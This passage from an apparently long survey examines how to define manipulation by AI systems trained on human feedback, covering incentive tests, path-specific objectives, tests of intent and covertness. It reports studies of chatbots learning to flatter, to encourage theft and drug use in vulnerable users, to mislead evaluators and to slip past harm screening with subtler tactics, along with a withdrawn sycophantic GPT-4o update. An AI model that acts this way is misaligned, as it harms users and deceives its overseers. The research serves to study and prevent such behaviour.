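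Kenton and colleagues accept such a broad definition for reasons of safety and security. They would rather know about all of these behaviours, including those that help people, and then decide which to reduce. They are particularly concerned that a badly specified training process might lead an agent to manipulate people into giving it better feedback, or that an agent might persuade the person who controls its access to give it more freedom, such as an internet connection or control of physical equipment. For someone guarding against the second danger, it is reasonable to check a few harmless jokes, because checking a joke takes little effort and missing a successful attempt could do great harm.

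This is a good reason to use a broad definition for monitoring, but a weaker reason to use the incentive test. A broad monitoring rule is useful if it misses little, but the incentive test misses the flattering chatbot that developers trained against a frozen reward model. On a strict reading, the benefit condition of Kenton and colleagues misses it too.

### What a broad label costs in bans and audits

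Researchers can use the incentive test to decide what to examine, but a regulator might use it to decide which products to ban. A ban on everything that fails the test would cover the mathematics software as well as the feed that keeps a teenager up at night. The regulator could exempt education and therapy, but exempting anything called educational would let in bad products, including the app that makes students dependent on it. A more careful exemption, say for software that leaves students better able to work alone, would need a criterion other than the incentive. That criterion would then decide which products were banned, with almost no contribution from the incentive test.

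An overly broad test does less harm when it is used to select systems for audit, because an auditor can examine a system and clear it. But auditors have limited time and need to know which systems to examine first. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 1,000 systems that learn from live human responses, and 50 of them are manipulative in a way that anyone would object to. If the incentive test flags all 1,000, the chance that a flagged system is one of the 50 is 5%, the same as before the test. A test that flagged the 50 and only 150 others would raise the chance to 25% and save 800 audits. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a test that flags every system in a group can't help an auditor choose among them.

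The incentive test is somewhat informative, because it separates this group from systems that don't learn from live responses. But it would put pressure on some of the wrong companies. A company whose system flatters users could avoid the label by moving to a frozen reward model and keeping the flattery, while a company that sells good tutoring software would have to give up what makes the software good.

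### Rewarding predicted clicks

The alternative is to leave the definition of manipulation open and use incentives to decide how to build a system. Developers would examine an incentive to change people and perhaps remove it, but its presence wouldn't show that the system is manipulative. Krueger and colleagues note that this approach lets developers discourage a whole class of strategies without foreseeing each one.

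The simplest version is the proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. An example with numbers shows how this is meant to work. Suppose a reader clicks on ordinary political posts with probability 0.5 and on angry ones with probability 0.3. Seeing one angry post changes him, and from then on he clicks on angry posts with probability 0.8. The recommender chooses two posts:

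| Choice | Expected actual clicks | Clicks predicted from his original preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two ordinary posts | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Two angry posts | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

A recommender rewarded for actual clicks shows the user two angry posts, because the second gains more clicks than the first loses, while one rewarded for predicted clicks shows two ordinary posts.

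Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model of the user's preferences will go out of date. If he becomes interested in gardening for reasons unrelated to the platform, the recommender will keep treating him as uninterested. The developers could update the model from his recent clicks, but those clicks also reflect the recommender's influence on him. To update it safely, the developers would need to know which changes in his tastes would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem.

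Another difficulty is where the predictions come from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines the causal influence diagram for the predicted-clicks proposal. It adds a second node for each variable to represent the rule that determines it, such as how people's opinions respond to posts or how the system calculates predicted clicks. Developers commonly train click predictors on past user data. If they do so here, the way people's opinions respond to posts affects the data, which affect the predictions, which in turn affect what the recommender learns to do.

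To extend the example, suppose that half of the angry posts in the training data went to readers who had already seen one. The predictor will then estimate the chance of a click on an angry post at (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55. This is higher than the 0.5 for ordinary posts, so the recommender will show angry ones. If angry posts didn't change people, the estimate would have been 0.3 and the recommender would have shown ordinary posts. So what it recommends depends on how its recommendations influence people, even though the original diagram has no path by which it could gain from influencing them. *Discovering Agents* treats this kind of adaptation as a sign of goal-directed influence.

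This doesn't refute the proposal as Everitt and colleagues stated it, because they required the predictions to describe the original user, unaffected by earlier posts. But two systems can have the same diagram even if only one meets that requirement. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues conclude that this kind of diagram is reliable only when nothing else in the model affects the rules that determine everything other than the system's decisions. To show that they have removed an incentive, developers therefore need to document both the reward and how they trained the predictor.

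### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea of predicted clicks by dividing the system's environment into a delicate state and a robust state. The delicate state is whatever is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily made worse by deliberate action). The robust state is everything else. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, but the bandwidth a video uses is robust, because a company knows what bandwidth costs.

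A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its possible values may have no ethical ranking, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine, as with political views. A ranking may exist that nobody trusts the developers to write down. The law may also forbid rewarding a system for changing the state, as with the market price of a share. Farquhar and colleagues think listing the preferences that users ought to have would be an unenviable task. Their method avoids this by removing the incentive to change preferences in any direction.

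Ordinary training scores an action by all of its effects. Write a for the action, Z_a for the delicate state that results from it and U for the reward. For a single decision, the score is

E[U(a, Z_a)]

A path-specific objective leaves out the effects that pass through the delicate state. The developers choose a default action ā and estimate what the delicate state would have been if the system had taken it. They then score every action as if the delicate state had turned out that way:

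E[U(a, Z_ā)]

In the diagram, this means deleting the arrows into the delicate state from the system's actions and from the robust state. No path then runs from the actions through the delicate state to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state.

Farquhar and colleagues call the imputed values of Z its natural distribution, and they describe three ways to estimate it. The most principled is to simulate how the state would develop under a trusted default policy. If that isn't possible, developers can use a rule for how the state usually develops, or hold it fixed, as the predicted-clicks proposal does.

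They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. An agent with ordinary training pushes them in. The path-specific agent's training treats the person's position as delicate, which means it scores every action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them therefore doesn't appear to clear the short way, so the agent goes the long way. The agent still responds to where the person is, and takes the short way if they fall into the river for some other reason, but it has no reason to move them.

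The agent also takes the short way if it has accidentally pushed the person in. By the same logic, a recommender that accidentally made a reader more extreme would then cater to that more extreme reader. The method removes a reason to cause the change, but it doesn't undo the change or stop the system from benefiting from it.

Safety therefore also depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, the assumption that a system's side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad if the system isn't trying to change that state. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live among influences that pull in many directions. But they also note that stability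 could fail if the posts a user finds most interesting would also radicalise him. In that case, a system designed only to interest him would still radicalise him.

Farquhar and colleagues saw something like this in their own experiment, which used a simulation by Krueger and colleagues with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation is built so that users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommendations speed it up because they show people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove and is a matter of degree, so developers would have to measure it for each system.

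### Choosing which states are delicate

Path-specific objectives require a list of delicate states instead of a definition of manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues call drawing up this list "a complicated ethical decision". In their simulation, the list included users' preferences but not their loyalty, meaning how often they used the service. They reasoned that a service should not try to change what people like but may build loyalty by serving them well. Building loyalty is harmless in the simulation because users become more loyal only when they get good recommendations.

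On a real platform, loyalty can also grow because the feed has weakened a teenager's resolve to stop using it. The retention measures at Kuaishou and Pinterest would record this the same way as a satisfied user's loyalty. If developers remove the feed's incentive to influence loyalty, they therefore also remove its incentive to be worth coming back to, but if they keep it, the feed still has an incentive to build compulsive habits.

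The same problem is worse for the tutor. Suppose its developers decide that students' beliefs are delicate, as beliefs seem to be for a political recommender. In the earlier calculation, the tutor under ordinary training expected 0.60 of a thumbs-up for explaining and 0.44 for the easy repeat. If the default action is the easy repeat, path-specific training scores both at 0.44, because it assumes that the student learns no more than she would have from the easy repeat. The tutor then has no reason to explain, and if students also find explanations tedious, it will avoid them. The exercise software would do no better, since its reward consists entirely of what students have learned.

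The developers could make a finer list that leaves off the student's understanding of fractions but includes her belief that she can't do mathematics without the app. This would probably produce a good tutor. But both items are beliefs, both affect the ratings she gives, and a diagram would represent them the same way. To separate them, the developers have to decide that one change is legitimate and the other isn't, which is the question the incentive test was supposed to answer. They also have to think of the bad changes in advance, because the system still has an incentive to influence any state they leave off the list.

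How much judgement the method needs depends on the system. Developers can put political opinions on a news service's list as long as they agree that the service should not steer them, even if they disagree about which opinions are correct. This requires much less than a full account of good and bad influence, and the service can still keep its readers informed. Path-specific objectives therefore avoid much of the difficulty for systems that change people as a by-product. A therapy chatbot, however, has to be free to change its users' moods and their beliefs about themselves. Its developers would have to sort the changes within each of these, allowing relief from despair but not, for example, a growing conviction that only the chatbot understands them.

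## Requiring that the system act on the incentive

Sorting good changes from bad ones by hand is laborious. An alternative is to narrow the definition by looking at what the system does. A system is then manipulative only if it acts on its incentive to change people, meaning that it reliably behaves in the way that earns the reward. A feed that could gain by wearing down a teenager's resolve, but has never learned to, would no longer count as manipulative.

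### Why a system may not act on an incentive

Training finds rewarded behaviour by trial and error, so it can miss some. For example, the tutor gets a thumbs-up from 60% of students when it explains and from 44% when it sets an easy repeat. If its developers try each option on only five students, there is about a one in five chance that the easy repeat gets more thumbs-up, and the tutor may then learn to avoid explaining. Too little training or capacity can have the same effect.

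Krueger and colleagues distinguish hidden incentives from revealed ones, which can look the same from outside. Suppose a news recommender would predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable readers left. An incentive to drive them away then exists. It is hidden if the system would not learn to drive readers away even with unlimited capacity and training, for example because its training doesn't depend on who comes back. It is revealed if the system would learn to do so with enough capacity and training. A recommender with a revealed incentive may still keep all its readers, perhaps because it is hard to learn what drives people away or because another incentive outweighs this one, but a larger model or longer training could change that.

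### Definitions of intent

Even reliable behaviour may match an incentive only by coincidence. A tutor might explain everything because its developers first trained it on transcripts of patient teachers, rather than because of its students' ratings. Researchers therefore look for a link between the behaviour and its effect, which they usually call intent. Carroll and colleagues define intent in terms of reasoning or planning towards an objective. They stress that attributing intent to a system is not a claim about its mind or moral status and does not relieve designers of responsibility.

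Carroll and colleagues summarise two earlier attempts to make this precise. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner treat an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected reward according to its own model of the world. Hal Ashton, drawing on criminal law, defines a result as intended if the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action causes it, and benefits from it. The explaining tutor can easily meet both sets of conditions. It could have set the easy repeat, which earns less, and it can see from the next exercise whether the student has understood.

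Both definitions are hard to apply without access to the system's reward and its model of the world. In language models and many recommenders, any world model is implicit in the network, and nobody can read it directly.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intent by the reasons for choosing one policy over another. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, but he would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money, and destroying the car is a side effect.

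To state this formally, let π be the policy the system follows, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, U the total reward and X some outcome. Imagine that the system follows π̂ but X turns out as it would have under π. The system intended to cause X if, for some alternative π̂,

E[U(π̂, X_π)] ≥ E[U(π)]

In words, the alternative would have been at least as good if it had also produced X. The full definition allows X to be a set of outcomes, because people and systems can have several reasons at once. It holds each outcome fixed only in certain circumstances. It also requires that no smaller set would meet the condition, which excludes side effects.

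The tutor's policy π is to explain, which has an expected reward of 0.60. If students understood just as often when the tutor set the easy repeat instead, setting the repeat would also have an expected reward of 0.60. Explaining would then have no advantage, so the tutor intends its students to understand.

This differs from an instrumental control incentive, which exists if the system's influence over X makes any difference to its reward, for better or worse. Ward and colleagues prove that the two notions have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through X to the reward, so a diagram alone can't distinguish them. The tutor with tedious explanations, which sets the easy repeat, has an instrumental control incentive on its students' understanding but does not intend to leave them confused. If it explained and they still understood no more than after the easy repeat,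 it would earn only 0.24 instead of 0.40. Holding their confusion fixed makes explaining less attractive, so the tutor avoids explanations because they are tedious, not in order to keep students confused.

The definition therefore excludes some systems that the formal incentive test includes. But it helps much less with the cases that motivate the objection, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A recommender can offer a comedy, a drama or an addictive video. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama, and the recommender knows which each user prefers. Users watch anything that matches their taste, and they always watch the addictive video. The reward is 1 if the user watches, so two policies are optimal: matching each user's taste, or showing everyone the addictive video. Ward and colleagues call the first policy helpful and the second manipulative. Yet under both policies the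 recommender intends users to watch, because any other choice would be as good if they were certain to watch anyway.

The same example shows a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, on which a system intends a particular outcome only if that outcome is the best one possible. Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, and this earns more than anything the recommender can bring about. On their account, the recommender then intends people to watch only when they have fallen asleep, an outcome it can't influence. Ward and colleagues' account gives the opposite answer, which is more sensible.

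### Testing for intent

Because a system's internal model is hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system then acts differently. If so, the outcome was probably one of the reasons for its original behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the system always acts optimally after any such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

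The test can distinguish reliably achieving an outcome from intending it. One game-playing program was trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still carried on to the end of the level. By this test, it did not intend to collect coins, even though it had done so throughout training.

Ward and colleagues also tried the method informally on GPT-4. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Its advice changed once medical help was certain, which suggests GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him help.

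Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once he said he knew how. But the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have identified the recipe before, or the mention of C-4 may have led it to give harm more weight relative to helpfulness. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters people for their approval faces the same problem, because telling the chatbot that the user has already approved changes the conversation in other ways.

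*Discovering Agents* defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest using this definition to measure intent, because a system's behaviour looks planned if it adapts to keep or increase its influence on someone. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering depends instead on how the system would turn out if it were retrained without its influence on preferences. The two tests can give different results. For example, a chatbot might flatter everyone out of habit, including people who have already given their thumbs-up, and so show no intent on the first test. Retraining could still show that it acquired the habit because flattery raised ratings.

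A good tutor would count as intending its influence under any of these tests. It moves on once a student has added three fractions correctly, so it adapts to whether she understands. A tutor that kept explaining would be worse at teaching and would show less sign of intent.

### Two simulated recommenders

Krueger and colleagues found that a change of training method can lead a system to pursue an incentive it would otherwise have ignored. In their simulation, which Farquhar and colleagues later borrowed, a news recommender predicts which article a user will click on. In one version, they trained 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Ordinary training scored only the current prediction, but this selection could also favour recommenders that had made their users easier to predict. Over 20 runs, accuracy rose faster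 with selection, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, users' interests changed less with selection than with ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues built some drift in interests into the simulation, so the results are evidence only that selection can increase it.

The political recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation acted on its incentive to polarise users even though doing so gained it little. They compared it with a simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten of the 30 posts and then kept recommending the source with the most clicks per recommendation. The rule got about as many clicks without a strategy of polarising users, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy. The recommender also used this strategy on simulated users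 who were not in its training. It recommended what centrists already liked, since it could not polarise them, which suggests that it had learned which users it could influence to get more clicks.

### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues provide the most detailed demonstration with language models. They applied their loop of user feedback and retraining to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Another language model played the users, starting from 128,000 situations of four types. Users talked to a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, asked for a booking, sought advice about trying something risky, or asked for a view on a political question. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

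At first, every simulated user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, which harmful behaviour could turn in the chatbot's favour. The chatbot learned such behaviour within a few rounds, although outside the advice conversations it had shown almost none at the start. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged violence, theft and drug use in people who wanted encouragement. In the advice conversations, it left out the drawbacks of a risky choice, and in the political ones it agreed with even the most extreme views. In a talk about the experiment, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), Micah Carroll described a simulated user called Dora, who was addicted to lottery tickets and planned to steal money for more. The chatbot told her that she was only borrowing against her future winnings.

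Not everyone wants this from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users had descriptions implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they gave a thumbs-up when it validated what they wanted to do. The others had descriptions implying that they made their own decisions, and they preferred answers that were kind but set limits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the descriptions did not present the gameable users as gullible.

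This result complicates the requirement that a system "reliably" behave as its incentive rewards. Even if the chatbot misled every vulnerable user, the harmful behaviour would appear in at most 2% of all conversations. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. A test for pursuit therefore has to measure behaviour separately for different kinds of user, and the tester may not know in advance which kinds matter.

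Scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often did not change after training, even when all users were gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's.

The attempts to prevent the behaviour mostly failed. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations before the chatbot trained on them, using a general question about harm, a list of written principles or a five-point harm scale. In another version, they trained the chatbot against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Screening often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations,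 the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the screening model had passed.

In the booking conversations, screening stopped the chatbot from lying that it had made a booking, but it learned to talk people out of wanting one instead. When someone asked for film festival tickets, it said that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. Carroll compared this to a game of "whack a mole", because removing one manipulative behaviour may just lead to a subtler one as long as the incentive remains.

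Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent by letting a therapy chatbot write private reasoning before it answered. In an example from Carroll's talk, the chatbot wrote a plan to make a user's drug habit sound necessary and leave out the harms. More often, the reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user. This looks like planning to influence someone, and it would be strong evidence of intent if the text recorded how the model reached its answer. But earlier research has found that such text doesn't always do so, and Williams and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion. They do think training distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever had earned reward.

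These are early results from small models, and no real users took part. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Williams and colleagues concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. Optimising over up to ten exchanges did not make the behaviour significantly worse, apparently because training became unstable. Their paper does cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which approval training led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit individually, since the model usually has no information about them.

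The link between reward and users' beliefs in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* is broadly consistent with these results, but *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) casts doubt on the division into two fixed groups, concluding that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait. People's compliance varied with how a model framed its message, with appeals to authority and emotion having the strongest effects, some of which persisted a week later. An audience member at Carroll's talk had similarly asked whether someone might be gameable only when hungry. Carroll replied that in the simulation, a character trait determined who was gameable. If vulnerability comes and goes, a real chatbot would have to recognise vulnerable moments as well as vulnerable people, and far more than 2% of users might be exploitable at some time.

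### Evidence from deployed systems

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case in a widely used product. OpenAI says it trains each update on several rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It believes that the April changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, an incentive to flatter may have existed before those changes but been outweighed by other incentives. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so generally.

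OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Its trial with a small group of users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so flattery that won approval would have looked like an improvement. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good signals from users. The flattery problem was clear two days after the rollout, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night.

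The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change might discourage flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But as with YouTube's longer horizons, it could also reward slower kinds of influence.

OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The trial of the Meta chatbot trained on heart emojis does this better, because it compared versions that put different weights on predicted hearts. The most heavily weighted version received more hearts, which suggests that it had learned something about what real users reward. But its affectionate farewells are poor evidence that it tried to prolong conversations, since a farewell normally ends one. For engagement training, the small rise in return visits at Kuaishou shows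 that a system can act on an incentive to change habits, but not how much of the rise came from better recommendations and how much from weaker self-control.

Evidence about language models more generally is harder to tie to training. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear how much of these models' flattery came from reinforcement learning and how much from the text they first learned from. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classes chatbot output that steers users towards prolonged or repeated interaction as a dark pattern, the usual term for interface design that works against its users. It applies this label regardless of what caused the output.

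*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how much those techniques change what people believe and do (efficacy). Pursuit is closer to propensity, since a system can try often and fail. Neither of these two studies compares models trained on approval or engagement with models trained in other ways, so they can't show whether such training produced the behaviour.

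### Which systems the condition removes

Requiring that a system act on its incentive excludes systems that have not learned to do so and those that influence someone once by chance. A tester can check how a system behaves, or whether it adapts, without first deciding whether its influence is manipulative. But the requirement does little to separate good influence from bad. Suppose that, of the regulator's 1,000 systems, 300 have not learned to act on their incentives, and none of these is among the 50 manipulative ones. That leaves 700 flagged systems, and the 650 that are not manipulative include every tutor that works. The chance that a flagged system is manipulative rises from 5% to about 7%.

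When people use a system to change themselves, it is useful to the extent that it pursues its incentive to influence them, so better training makes it more likely to meet the condition of acting on that incentive. The tutor that learned to avoid explaining because of five unlucky students would not count as manipulative, but further training would bring it back under the definition as it became a better tutor.

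A weaker notion of intent also fails to separate manipulative systems from benign ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without being aware of an intent to do so, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This description arguably fits both a feed trained on viewing time and a tutor trained on thumbs-up ratings. The tutor explains because explaining earns approval, and the same training would have taught it to flatter if flattery had earned more.

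Requiring that the system intend to exploit people would exclude the good tutor and keep the app that makes students dependent on it, but only if dependence has already been judged to be exploitation and understanding has not. Both systems intend a change in the student, and they intend it in the same way under Ward and colleagues' definition, since the numbers in the two examples are identical. The definition of manipulation would therefore still need a separate account of which changes are exploitative.

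Dropping the condition also creates a problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a definition that requires an incentive, covertness and harm, but not intent. Suppose a recommender shows a random video once in every 20 recommendations to discover what people like, and one of these draws a lonely man into a conspiracy theory without his noticing. He watches more afterwards, so the choice was rewarded. Under this definition, that would be manipulation, although the recommender picked the video by chance and may never do anything similar again. Carroll and colleagues find the definition somewhat too lax. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure intent or to decide how much of it is enough, which makes it difficult to target when trying to reduce manipulation. The harm to the man is the same even though the choice was random, so a definition based only on effects on people would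 treat his case like any other.

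## Requiring that the influence be covert

The man in the last example does not notice that the recommendations he gets are changing him, but a student who opens a maths tutor knows that it is meant to change what she understands. Whether a system has an incentive, or acts on it, depends on the system and its training, while covertness depends on how aware the person is of the influence. A definition that requires covertness would therefore seem not to count the tutor as manipulative.

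### Consent and resistance

In *Online Manipulation*, the best-known account of this kind, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulation is hidden influence. They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. The second condition matters because people overlook many things that they would notice if they looked. A student may never think about why her tutor asks her questions, for example, but the reason would be obvious to her if she did.

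The account separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which work only if the person notices the argument or threat. Carroll and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because a person who is unaware of an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it, which undermines her autonomy. The student can consent to the tutor by opening it, and she can ask for another explanation or close the app. A teenager who thinks her feed simply shows her what she enjoys has no reason to guard against videos that wear down her resolve to stop watching.

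Requiring covertness might even distinguish the tutor from the app that makes students dependent, although the two have the same diagram, probabilities and rewards. Students know that the tutor is teaching them, but they probably don't know that the other app's finished answers are making them dependent on it.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes the link with autonomy. It argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This weakens one reason for caring about covertness but does not affect the point about consent. If a feed secretly steers how an adult spends her evenings, she has had no chance to refuse, even if she is still as capable of running her own life.

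A companion article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online manipulation more narrowly, as the covert use of information technology to influence people's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Like a requirement that the system intend to exploit people, the condition about exploiting vulnerabilities could exclude the tutor even if the influence didn't have to be covert, so we have to consider covertness separately.

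### What the person may not know

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a usable definition has to specify what is hidden, which might be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was produced. If hiding how the influence was produced is enough, any attempt to influence someone with unlabelled AI-generated text is manipulative. Franklin and colleagues draw on a similar list, in which a person may be unaware of the attempt, of how it works or of its effects. Users of systems that learn from people's responses may be unaware of at least four things. The entries below are guesses about typical users.

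| What may be hidden | A student using the tutor | A teenager using the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That a system is operating | She knows | She knows |
| That it is changing her | She knows, and wants it to | She often doesn't notice |
| What its developers train it to maximise | She doesn't know that it is thumbs-up ratings | She doesn't know that it is return visits |
| The means it is using now | She can't tell why it chose this exercise | She can't tell why it chose this video |

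The two users differ only in whether they know the system is changing them, and even this difference does not always hold. Many teenagers know that their feed has changed their habits, and a student may not notice that she is no longer afraid of fractions.

### A dilemma about ignorance

If any of these kinds of ignorance is enough to make influence covert, then the tutor's influence is covert, and so is the influence of nearly every other system. Carroll and colleagues observe that many AI systems may already meet the condition because people don't understand how they work or what influence they have, and that even the designers don't fully understand them. In the regulator's example, probably all 700 systems that act on their incentives would count as covert, so the chance that a flagged system is manipulative would stay at about 7%.

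Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring covertness by how poorly people understand a system, which researchers could estimate by asking people to predict what it will do. On that measure, a neural network that teaches fractions well is far more covert than a harmful feed that lists the day's most-liked posts in order. The same difficulty arises without AI, since people rarely know what influences them. Klenk cites psychological research suggesting that many decisions come from processes that never reach conscious deliberation, and much of the influence that works through those processes seems legitimate.

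The definition could instead count only some kinds of ignorance. Choosing a single row of the table requires no prior judgment about which systems manipulate, but it doesn't separate the tutor from the feed. If the person must be unaware that a system is operating, the definition covers a bot that poses as a member of a support group, but neither the tutor nor the feed. If she must be unaware of what the developers train the system to maximise, the definition covers both until the companies publish that information, and then it covers neither.

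To separate the two, one has to say whose ignorance matters. Perhaps the student doesn't need to know why the tutor chose this exercise, because it serves the purpose she came for, while the teenager ought to know why the feed chose this video, because it serves the company against her interests. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what a company owes its users, and "against her interests" already contains the verdict that covertness was supposed to help reach. Carroll and colleagues themselves doubt that one can say, independently of context, how unaware a person must be.

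A more promising version counts influence as covert when it differs from what people ordinarily assume about it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet doesn't know the psychology behind such pictures, but she correctly assumes that health officials want to put her off smoking, so nothing important is hidden from her. This version depends less on a prior verdict, because one can find out what people assume by asking them. It still misclassifies both main examples. Students probably assume that the tutor chooses exercises to teach them, but its training rewards it for their approval, so its influence would count as covert even if it taught very well. The feed's influence would not count as covert for a cynical teenager who correctly assumes that it is built to hook her. Excusing the tutor because the students' mistake is harmless would make the verdict depend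 on harm rather than covertness.

Another version asks whether the person would object if someone told her how the system was influencing her. This relies on her judgment instead of the theorist's, so it avoids part of the dilemma. But someone still has to choose what to tell her. "This tutor does whatever gets it a thumbs-up" and "this tutor gives the explanations that students like best" could describe the same training, and she might object to one description and accept the other. Requiring that she be told everything relevant raises the same dilemma again, because one has to say what is relevant.

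### Whether "covert" can be made objective

Covertness also probably can't be specified objectively enough to train a system to avoid it. If covert influence means influence that works through people's biases and emotions, the same post would be covert for one person and not for another, since any post will play on some reader's biases or upset someone. Whose reactions count might end up depending on social norms.

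One reply is that a recommender can use covert methods without aiming to. Its developers reward it for clicks and don't train it to avoid covert methods, so it will use them if they are the easiest way to get clicks. This explains how covert influence could arise without anyone wanting it, but it assumes that there is a difference between using covert methods and not using them.

One attempt to define the difference compares a person to a bacterium. Channels in a bacterium's membrane control what comes in, and a substance that enters through a channel differs from a needle that pierces the membrane. A person's senses and ways of interpreting what she perceives might form a similar boundary, and manipulation would then be influence that gets past it without her letting it in. Probability theory has a formal counterpart, the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a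 system from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket.

However, flattery and explanations both reach a person through the eyes and ears, and both alter the brain. To say that flattery pierces the boundary while an explanation passes through a channel, one would have to define the boundary in a way that distinguishes them. That looks no easier than defining covertness, and the mathematics doesn't specify how to do it.

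Asking people what they noticed doesn't establish whether the influence was covert either. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them in a particular way may prompt them to say yes.

### Manipulation in plain view

Requiring covertness also excludes some influence that most people would call manipulative. Klenk collects several examples in *(Online) Manipulation*, including one by Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. The guilt trip can work even if it is obvious to her. In an example by Moti Gorin, a man is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. Without hiding his aim, he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes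 the pleasures of being drunk until she relapses and loses the promotion.

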